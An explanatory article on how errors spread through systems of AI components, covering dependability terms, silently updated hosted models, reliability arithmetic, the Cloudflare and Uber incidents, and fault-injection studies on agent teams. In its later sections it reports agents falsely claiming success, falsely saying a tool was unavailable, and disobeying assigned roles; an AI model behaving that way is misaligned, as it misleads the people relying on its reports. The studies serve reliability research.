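# Trust and failure propagation in distributed AI systems

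## What makes a system of AI components hard to trust?

A distributed AI system consists of several separately built parts that run on their own but depend on one another's outputs. At least some of these parts are trained on data. The parts often belong to different organisations. For example, one company might train a language model (a program that produces text in response to text), another might rent out the machines it runs on, and a third might supply the documents it works from. Anyone who relies on the final result relies on all of these parts, usually without being able to inspect them. Researchers who study failure propagation examine whether a mistake in one part dies out or grows as it passes through the system, and whether tests of the parts can show this in advance.

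### Faults, errors and failures

An insurer might settle small claims with three agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks, often by calling tools such as a search engine. The retriever finds the customer's policy in an archive. The extractor copies out the relevant facts, most importantly the maximum the policy will pay. The decider compares that limit with the claim and sets the payment.

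A component is any separately built part that takes inputs and gives outputs. Each agent is a component, and so is the archive's search engine. The system's topology is the pattern of which components send messages to which, and here it is a straight line. The insurer could add an orchestrator, a component that assigns work to the other three and checks or combines what they return. The topology would then be a star, with every message passing through the orchestrator.

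Now suppose the archive holds two versions of one customer's policy. The old version pays up to €5,000 and the new one up to €8,000, and nobody has marked the old one as out of date. The customer claims €6,000. The retriever returns the old version, the extractor copies the €5,000 limit, and the customer receives €1,000 too little.

The standard terms for these events come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with computer services that people can justifiably rely on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault, which is the cause, from an error, which is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a failure, which is the wrong service the system delivers. The missing mark in the archive is the fault. It may lie dormant for years until some input activates it, as this claim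 did. The wrong limit is an error, and the short payment is a failure.

Whether the outdated policy counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When it leaves the retriever, it is still an internal error for the insurer's system as a whole. For the extractor, it is a failure of the retriever and an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe the propagation of errors between components as a repetition of this step. An error reaches the edge of component A, the service that A gives to B becomes incorrect, and A's failure causes new errors in B. An error can also leave no trace in the result, which engineers call masking. If the customer had claimed €3,000, for example, the decider would have paid the full sum under either version of the policy.

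### Forms of distributed AI system

Pipelines with learned parts are the oldest kind of system built from AI components. In a driver-assistance system, a trained vision model might label the objects in a camera image and pass the labels to conventional software that controls the brakes. The order of the steps is fixed, and the messages are mostly numbers or labels in an agreed format.

Teams of language-model agents are less rigidly structured than pipelines. The agents exchange messages in ordinary prose, an orchestrator may decide the order of work as it goes along, and the agents can act on the world by sending emails or changing databases. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that such teams can fail in all the ways a single agent can, and also in their handoffs, aggregation and collective behaviour. The insurer's system combines the fixed order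 of a pipeline with the free-text messages of a team.

Federated training differs because the components build the model itself together. For example, several hospitals might each train a copy of a shared model on their own patient records. They send only the resulting numerical changes to a coordinator, which must combine them into the next version without being able to inspect them. An error in these changes becomes part of the model and affects every later use rather than a single claim.

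### Trust, and the evidence for it

To trust a component is to rely on it without checking its output. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and they add that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where no alternative exists. On their account, the amount of trust depends on the design, so system A trusts B more when it has fewer means of tolerating B's failures. The insurer's extractor works on whatever document it receives, and nothing in the pipeline tests whether the policy is current. The extractor therefore trusts the retriever, whether or not anybody decided that it should. Only evidence about the retriever can show whether that trust is justified.

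Engineers usually have a good deal of evidence for trusting conventional components. A specification states what a pump controller or a payment program must do, so a tester can tell right from wrong. Engineers also know from long experience how such components break, and can often design them to fail in a convenient way. A "fail-silent" component, for instance, stops sending anything when it fails. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) lists formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification), testing, fault tolerance and known operating limits as the grounds of trust in traditional systems, and says this trust "is not blind; it is based on evidence." The standard can be very high. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a standard that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and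 colleagues, 2026) cites as a model for AI.

Conventional software can be a mess too. Avižienis and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf components come with incomplete or incorrect specifications and undiscovered faults, and that most of the faults left in large programs are hard to reproduce. But somebody wrote each line, and an engineer with access and patience can usually work out what a given line does.

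### Three sources of opacity

A component is opaque if nobody can work out from its design how it will behave on a new input. An AI component may be opaque for three separate reasons, and the remedy for one does little about the others.

The most basic reason is that AI components learn their behaviour from examples. Training adjusted a very large number of numerical parameters in the insurer's extractor until its outputs on example documents looked right, so nobody wrote a rule for recognising a payment limit. The behaviour, as Sifakis puts it, emerges from the interaction of those parameters, and even someone who has all of them cannot tell from them what the extractor will do with an oddly worded policy. The insurer can specify what it wants from the extractor, but no design document explains how the extractor does it, so testers have to find its failure modes by trial.

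The system is also hard to trust because the insurer probably rents its models, sending text to a provider's machines and getting text back. It can't see the parameters or the provider's hidden instructions, safety filters and rules for routing requests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose about these things. Publishing a model's parameters only partly helps, because the numerical precision at which a host runs the model can also affect its answers, and only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, states the precision it uses for each model. Customers could test the models from outside, but the terms of service of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or contain clauses against competing products that might cover such testing.

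A hosted model can also change while its name and address stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where developers test a new version of a library and adopt it explicitly. Abraham and Bucknall found that one DeepSeek model name covered ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded these in its release notes, so an attentive customer could have followed them. But no customer of any of the nine developers can verify that the model now answering is the one described in the published safety evaluation. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which lets an evaluator confirm later that nothing has changed.

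*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect when hosted models change without notice. The researchers send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and record the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests that someone has altered the model or the infrastructure it runs on. Over more than four months of hourly queries to 189 hosted models, the researchers flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published parameters. That comes to 0.86 changes per model per year, so a pipeline of three such models would undergo two or three a year. The rate varied widely, from zero for OpenAI's 19 models to more than two a year at the host Fireworks. The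 changes remain unconfirmed. Of the providers that the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said that it makes changes regularly.

Updates can leave users unable to say why the current version of a system gives a different output from the previous one on the same input, a problem the philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls update opacity. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that this undermines reliance that had been well founded. For example, claims staff may have learned over months that the extractor misreads handwritten amendments, so they check those by hand. After an update, the extractor may make its errors elsewhere while the staff keep checking the amendments. Announcing every change would give users too much detail, and freezing the system would leave it out of date, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing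 only changes large enough to affect how people should rely on it. Pan and colleagues take a stricter line on testing, holding that evidence about a system applies only to the exact configuration tested and that any change of model, document collection or tool requires retesting the parts it affects. In a pipeline whose parts have three owners, a change by any one of them can make the test results out of date.

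### The same input, a different answer

An unchanged component can still give different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate, since language models normally choose each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation, because providers process many customers' requests together, and the size and mix of the batch can change the rounding in the arithmetic. The next request may also run on a different chip.

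Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is how often it succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

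An average score can hide changes in results from one run to the next. The particle-physics benchmark *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models on the same 28 tasks five times, on local machines under fixed settings. Average scores hardly moved, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. Yet 49 of the 280 pairings of model and task switched between pass and fail at least once. The instability is greater on longer professional tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found that between 18 and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial and fail over five identical runs. This matters particularly in pipelines, because the decider receives the extractor's output from a single run.

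Small changes to the input can also lower a model's accuracy, even when they leave the correct answer unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with altered multiple-choice questions. Among word-level changes such as typos and stray spaces, the most harmful lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. Part of these drops may be run-to-run variation, because the study ran each question only once in each form. Both models are now old, but the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested with reworded instructions showed only modest improvement.

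In a chain of AI components, small variations in one component's output can change what the next one does. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents repeating a task mostly call the same tools in the same order but vary details such as search queries, date formats and phrasing. The next component has to read these details. If the extractor writes "3 April" on one run and "04/03" on another, the decider may treat them differently even if both are correct.

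### Errors that look like answers

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. For example, a database that cannot find a record returns an error code, so the program that called it can try again or stop. AI agents cope well with signalled failures. When Rabanser and colleagues inserted timeouts and error messages into agents' tool calls, most models did nearly as well as before, although many of them did worse after a harmless rewording of their instructions.

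A language model's wrong answer seldom shows any sign of being wrong, because it has the grammar, format and often the confidence of a right one. Sediqin and colleagues compared agents' closing reports with an independent regrading of the work and found false claims of success from every model they tested. They note that this shows the report was false, not that the agent "knew" it. Asking a model how sure it is helps only partly. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models' stated confidence came closer to their real success rate overall. But on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks, it had not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

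A system can fail even when no component has made a visible mistake. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician follows. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, uses the term non-compositionality for cases where components pass their own checks but fail together because their assumptions are incompatible. The insurer's outdated policy is an example. The document is genuine, the extractor copied the limit correctly, and the payment follows from the limit. Checking the format of the messages would not reveal the error, and neither would comparing the extractor's figure with the document it was given. Some component would have to look up which version of the policy was in force.

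## How does one component's error become a system failure?

In the insurer's pipeline, the outdated policy costs the customer money only if the extractor and the decider let the wrong limit through. A component that receives a wrong input can pass the error on, mask it, amplify it or turn it into a different kind of error. Whether the whole system fails depends on which of these happens at each step.

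### What a component does with a wrong input

The extractor passes the error on by accurately copying the €5,000 limit. Errors usually get passed on when no component has the job of checking for them. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies and held documents that the other agents could not see. The agents sometimes redid a calculation, but no agent ever fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim.

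Masking is still common. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, collected 1,828 traces (step-by-step records of a run) from teams of agents. They used a language model to mark local errors that did not decide the result by themselves, and it found such errors in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. Excluding trivial cases, the teams corrected or worked around 72.2% of these errors and carried the other 27.8% forward. These figures overstate how well the teams tolerate errors, because the count excludes errors that did decide a result.

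When an error was dealt with, it was usually by the agent that made it. Agents corrected 20.3% of the marked errors they made and got round another 14.3% by switching to a different method. An orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%, and later agents repaired only 1.4%. In Huang and colleagues' examples of self-recovery, the agent could see a sign of the error, such as a web page without the answer or algebra that ended in an impossible equation. The outdated policy gives the extractor no such sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a different collection of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors, perhaps because those errors also gave no clear sign.

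A component amplifies an error when it turns one wrong input into several wrong outputs or a much larger mistake. Suppose the insurer's orchestrator wrote the €5,000 limit into a summary and attached it to every later claim under the same type of policy. A single bad lookup would reduce many payments. Rong He (2026) points out in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* that an error in a subordinate agent's working text disappears when that agent finishes, but one in the top agent's working text stays for the rest of the run. Researchers can measure amplification by planting an error and counting the agents that repeat it.

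Transformation is harder to spot. One agent in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched web pages by running a script. When other agents accept a report like this, they stop trying, and a disabled tool becomes a false statement that the whole team works from. In other runs, the final document described files as "not provided" when an agent that nobody had contacted had them. A reader of that document would look for the fault in the archive rather than in the agent that failed to ask for the files.

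### The arithmetic of a chain

Engineers often estimate the reliability of a chain from the reliability of its stages. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the rule for a chain whose result is right if, and only if, every stage is right. Write ρ₁, ρ₂, … ρₖ for the share of cases that each of the *k* stages gets right, and *R* for the share that the whole chain gets right. Then

1 − [(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − ρ₂) + … + (1 − ρₖ)] ≤ *R* ≤ the smallest of the ρ's.

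The upper limit holds because the chain cannot be right more often than its least reliable stage. The lower limit comes from adding up the stages' failure rates. If two stages fail on the same case, the sum counts that case twice, so it can exceed the chain's failure rate but never fall below it. If the stages err independently, *R* is the product of the ρ's.

A chain of ten stages that are each right 99% of the time is right between 90% and 99% of the time. It reaches 99% if all ten stages fail on exactly the same inputs, and drops to 90% if no two ever fail on the same input. Independent errors give 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, which is close to the bottom of the range because two rare failures seldom coincide by chance. With unequal stages, say a retriever at 99%, an extractor at 95% and a decider at 90%, the range is 84% to 90%, and independent errors give 84.6%. Shekkizhar and colleagues write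 that a system whose agents don't check one another "inherits the reliability of its least reliable participant", which is the best case for a chain of this kind.

The limits on the chance of a faultless run become less useful to an engineer as the chain gets longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calculates that if each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Without the assumption of independence, the chance at 69 steps could be anywhere from 31% to 99%.

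The rule also assumes that no later stage masks an earlier error. The insurer pays the €3,000 claim correctly despite the wrong policy, so its system can be right more often than its retriever. The estimate can also be too high, because the payment may be wrong even when every stage passes its own test, as with the €6,000 claim.

Multiplying the stages' accuracy rates gives the exact chance that every stage is right, even if their errors aren't independent, provided the insurer measures each stage on the inputs it receives when all the earlier stages have been right. But a decider that scores 90% on tidy test documents may do worse on the extractor's real output, in which case using the 90% figure would overstate that chance.

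*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* allows for masking by modelling a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run may become contaminated by an error, and a contaminated run may recover or fail. Suppose a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing at each step. If its chance of recovering is also 5%, half of all contaminations end in failure, but if that chance is 45%, only one in ten does. In this model, a system's survival over a long run depends mainly on how well it detects and repairs errors.

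### Whether errors build up evenly

The same multiplication has served as an argument against language models in general. They write one token at a time, so if each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens would be right only 37% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that models plainly do write coherent text over many pages. They argue that most of the risk falls on a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. Their formula for the chance that a text of *n* tokens is right is

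(1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*),

where *k* is the number of key tokens, *e*_key is their error rate and *e*_non is the much lower rate for the others. Take a text of 1,000 tokens of which 90 are key, with a 1% error rate on those and none elsewhere. It comes out right 40% of the time. A 1% error rate on every token would give about 0.004%.

The objection to a uniform error rate is convincing, but the stronger conclusion, that accuracy need not decay exponentially with text length, is less convincing. It requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues cite evidence that roughly 9% of tokens depend on distant context, but a fixed share of 9% would still give exponential decay, only at a slower rate. They present the slower growth of key tokens as a hypothesis and acknowledge that no one has yet measured the three quantities together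 on one benchmark. Their account also concerns tokens within a single text, and they leave the link to the steps of an agent's work for later research.

Over many steps, errors can also build up faster than the product of the steps' success rates suggests. *LEAD* (2026) reports that models' accuracy falls rapidly on long puzzles even when every step is easy. One possible reason is self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates, from researchers' reading of failed agent runs, that something like this occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household-task test ALFWorld. These figures are rough because whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement.

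The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. If so, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. After further analyses, Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that average failure rates across tasks cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works, because they mix changes within a task with differences between tasks. If half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50%, the average risk is 30% in the first hour but about 24% in the second, because more of the hard tasks have already failed. This drop could wrongly suggest that agents become more reliable as they work. System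 designers should therefore treat the product of the steps' success rates as a baseline, since a real chain may do better or worse.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a faulty input file for a machine-learning model made many websites unreachable. The model belongs to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' sites. Its Bot Management service uses the model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program rather than a person. The model takes its list of features, the traits it uses for the score, from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025).

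At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that supplies this file. The query that builds the file did not specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it returned duplicate entries. The file normally lists about 60 features, but the new version had more than 200. The proxies, which route traffic, had a limit of 200 features because they reserve memory in advance.

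The two versions of the proxy then in use reacted differently to the same bad file. The newer one crashed and visitors saw error pages, so the failure was signalled. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. This failure was unsignalled because the wrong score was in the usual format.

The error also spread to services that relied on the proxies. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page used a Cloudflare security check that had also failed. Debugging tools used so much computing power to record the crashes that they slowed other traffic. Cloudflare restored most traffic by 14:30, but a backlog of login attempts then overloaded the dashboard for nearly another hour.

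Engineers took a while to find the fault, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare was changing the database in stages, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one. The engineers at first suspected an attack.

The query and the proxies that relied on its output caused the outage. The trained model played no part in it, and no test of the model's accuracy would have revealed the danger. The first remedy on Cloudflare's list is to treat configuration files from its own systems as cautiously as files from users.

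### The Uber test-vehicle crash of March 2018

In the Uber crash, the error began in a learned part of the system, and the software downstream made it worse. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded before the impact. Most of the software's object classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

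| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
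| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a stationary object, or as a vehicle or bicycle that would follow its lane. Keeping those positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's path. The classification errors thus led to wrong predictions, which did not trigger braking.

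At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay in effect masked perception errors, but here it delayed the response to a correct detection. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

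The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, and kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits permit even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

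### Common failures in teams of agents

Investigators can reconstruct a single accident in this detail, but they need many cases to learn which failures are common. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST, 2025), a widely used catalogue for teams of language-model agents, sorts observed failures into 14 modes in three categories. Three annotators who independently labelled traces agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they labelled only 15 traces. A language model labelled traces on a larger scale, and *Aegis* (2025) cites a kappa of 0.77 for the model's agreement with humans.

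The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, which are software kits for building such teams. Rong He counted how many traces show each category of failure at least once. Problems of system design, such as an agent disobeying its assigned role, appear in 58.1% of traces. Misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input, appears in 53.3%, and poor checking of the result appears in 55.2%. At least one failure mode appears in 75.3% of traces. The category figures add up to far more than that because most traces with a failure show more than one category, with an average of 2.2 of the three.

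MAST covers agents that share a goal. Shekkizhar and colleagues derived a separate list of 20 failure modes for agents with different owners, including cases where the two sides file contradictory records.

Labelled traces are good evidence of which problems occur, and which occur together, in the systems studied, but they are much weaker evidence of causes. If an agent misreads a policy and a reviewing agent misses the mistake, the run gets two labels, and correcting either problem might have prevented the failure. People also find causes hard to judge. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined clashes between programmers and their AI assistants. Human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, and the language model that labelled the full set matched the experts' final verdict on cause in 72% of cases.

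Rong He found that misalignment was more common in MAST traces with more handoffs between agents, and estimated that about one instruction in sixteen goes off target. But a run that has already gone wrong tends to loop and produce extra handoffs, so misalignment may cause some of the handoffs. In the data from Huang and colleagues, agents carried forward 23% of the marked errors in successful runs and 17% in failed ones, so an uncorrected error in a trace is not enough to explain a failure.

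Intervening in a run gives better evidence. Huang and colleagues restored failed runs to the point just before a marked error, then continued them both with the faulty step corrected and with the error left in. For a team built on the MetaGPT framework, 47.2% of the failed runs succeeded with the correction and 1.0% without it. Four of the seven set-ups showed a clear benefit. In one of the other three, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded on replay with the error still in place, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the correction's effect. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the corrections, which may have contributed useful work as well as removing the error.

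Researchers can also start from a known cause. *Aegis* inserted MAST's 14 failure modes into agents' work, producing 9,533 traces in which researchers knew what had gone wrong and where.

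## How far do errors spread among language-model agents?

*Aegis* uses fault injection, in which researchers insert an error into a working system to measure how many agents pick it up and how often it spoils the result. Findings vary widely between teams. In some, a single false statement reaches every agent, while in others the later agents remove more errors than they add.

### How fault injection works

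A fault-injection test compares clean runs, in which the team works normally, with perturbed runs, in which the same team does the same tasks with an error added. Suppose the insurer processes 100 old claims normally, then processes them again while a script changes every €8,000 limit in the extractor's messages to €5,000. If the system pays 90 claims correctly in the clean runs and 70 in the perturbed ones, the error has lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. The insurer would have to repeat both sets several times because the agents' results normally vary between runs.

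Researchers studying how errors spread must first choose where to introduce them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools that introduce errors in different places. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite the description of an agent's role so that the agent still does its job but makes mistakes that are hard to spot. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages on their way to the next agent. By default, it alters every message from the chosen agent, replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

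Rewriting an agent's role imitates a badly built agent, but the experimenter cannot control how many errors it makes. Some of the rewritten agents in this study made none, and others gradually stopped following their instruction to make errors after their teammates asked for corrections. Altering the messages instead lets the experimenter set exactly how many errors there are and of what type.

Researchers also have to decide whether to score the final result or count the agents that adopt the error, and the two measures may differ widely. In the insurer's test, the decider might accept the false limit in all 100 cases, but only the claims above €5,000 would come out wrong. The adoption rate could then be 100% while the score for final results falls by 20 percentage points.

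### Team structure and the point of entry

Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested six existing systems of two to five agents. Each had one faulty agent, which was never the one that gave the final answer. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Performance dropped by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk back and forth, and by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams, which have one agent above the others. Without a faulty member, the teams had beaten a single agent by only about five points, so one bad agent could cancel the team's advantage.

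This ranking rests on only two systems per structure, and they differ in other ways too. The researchers attribute the small drop in the hierarchical systems to the top agent seeing several versions of the answer from agents doing the same job, so the protection may come from the duplicated work rather than the hierarchy. Both hierarchical systems also did all four tasks, while one linear system and one flat system did only programming, where errors did the most damage.

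Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, instead counted how often agents adopted an error. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. They tested six frameworks, with three or four agents in each team. An agent counted as adopting the error if its output stated the notice or relied on it, but not if it rejected the notice.

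In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it spread to all the workers as soon as the central agent adopted it. In meshes, where every agent reads every message, it reached every agent within three messages. All agents eventually adopted the error in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, a chain built with LangChain. The teams' reviewers did not reliably stop the error once it was spreading.

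The team's structure thus mainly affected how fast errors spread, and the point of entry mattered more. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, but one planted in a worker reached an average of only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Since one adopter in a team of four is already 25%, these averages suggest that in many runs even the worker that received the error did not adopt it, so the difference between the central agent and the workers partly reflects errors that no agent adopted.

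Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at the second step of a run, the agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 at the sixth. These figures show that a late correction has more to undo, but they don't measure how often late corrections fail.

### Which errors get through

Planting an error in an agent's standing instructions, the text it has most reason to trust, resembles the Cloudflare case, in which the proxies accepted a bad file from their own network. In a second series of tests on the same six frameworks, Xie and colleagues instead put the false claim in an ordinary message and checked whether it appeared in the team's finished work. Plainly stated false claims almost never appeared there. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step logic and calculation, where 46.7% of the results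 contained the false claim.

When Xie and colleagues framed the claim more credibly, it reached the finished work in 77 to 100% of cases in five of the frameworks, but in 32 to 52% of cases in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, so something else must explain the difference. The researchers suggest that it comes from how each framework routes messages and reuses their content.

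The programming tests by Huang, Zhou and colleagues also suggest that errors that are hard to spot do the most harm. Well-formed code that did not do what the task required lowered scores more than code with outright mistakes. Putting errors in more messages also did more damage than putting more errors in each message.

The harm an error does also depends on the task. A faulty agent lowered performance by 22.6% in programming, 9.9% in arithmetic, 5.4% in judging answers and 4.7% in translation. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, since one wrong line can make a program fail its tests, while one poor phrase lowers a translation's score by only a few points. The researchers also observed that agents often overlook errors in the more subjective tasks, because those tasks have no strict standard of correctness. An error may therefore spread as far among agents that translate as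 among agents that program, but lower the score less.

Using a stronger model did not clearly help. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o reduced the loss caused by altered messages only slightly, from 12.1% to 11.3%. The loss caused by rewritten roles grew from 11.4% to 18.2%, because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make subtle mistakes. Both models are now old. Later ones may be better at catching another agent's errors, but they are also better at following instructions, including faulty ones.

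Planted errors occasionally improved the result. The largest gain was 12.1%, for a GPT-3.5 system called MAD in which two agents debate and a third judges. An obvious mistake may have prompted the other debater to look more closely. The gain may also be partly due to chance, since the task had only 80 comparisons.

### Chains that reduce errors

Most chains in the tests described so far did badly, but in *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found chains in which errors shrank from one agent to the next. They asked questions on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, in 250 runs with two agents and 250 with three. Each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

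The researchers split every answer into single factual claims and gave it a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The score combines how closely the claims match a set of reference facts with a language model's judgement of them. Their amplification factor is

*A* = *H*_last / *H*_first,

where *H*_first and *H*_last are the scores of the first and last answers in the chain. A factor below 1 means that the chain has reduced errors overall. In two-agent chains the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84. In three-agent chains it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64. The experimental plan also lists chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but the paper reports no results for these.

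Jamshidi and colleagues also matched individual claims from one answer to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them and made another 19.4% less wrong. Errors persisted in 21.3% of claims and got worse in 7.3%. The agent deleted another 11.4%, and 3.8% were correct claims that it spoiled or removed. Such losses may explain why factual accuracy, which they measured separately, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can improve an answer's hallucination score by cutting doubtful claims, without adding any correct information.

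These average scores may have fallen partly because a different model was answering at each position, since the main runs seem to have always used the models in the same order. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for all first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for the third agents.

In a separate comparison of six agent orders, chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had scored 0.418 when it answered first, so it seemed to benefit from seeing the other models' answers. The improvement was a little over half of what the three-agent average suggests.

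These chains probably improved while others deteriorated mainly because their later agents could check the claims they received. A model that learned about photosynthesis in training can recognise a false claim about it, but general knowledge cannot tell an agent whether a company has moved its data, or whether the insurer's customer has a limit of €5,000 or €8,000. The division of labour also matters. Each agent in the question-answering chains rewrote the whole answer, so it could drop a mistake, whereas the tester in a software team works on whatever code the programmer has delivered.

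### Two measures of error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, while agents under an orchestrator amplify them only 4.4 times. These often-quoted figures come from comparing team designs on the mistakes that agents make naturally, without planting any errors.

The researchers tested nine models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, on six benchmarks. These covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Each model worked in five architectures:

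- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs a final step joins together without comparing them
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator directs the others and checks their work
- a hybrid, which adds some direct exchange between the agents to the centralised design.

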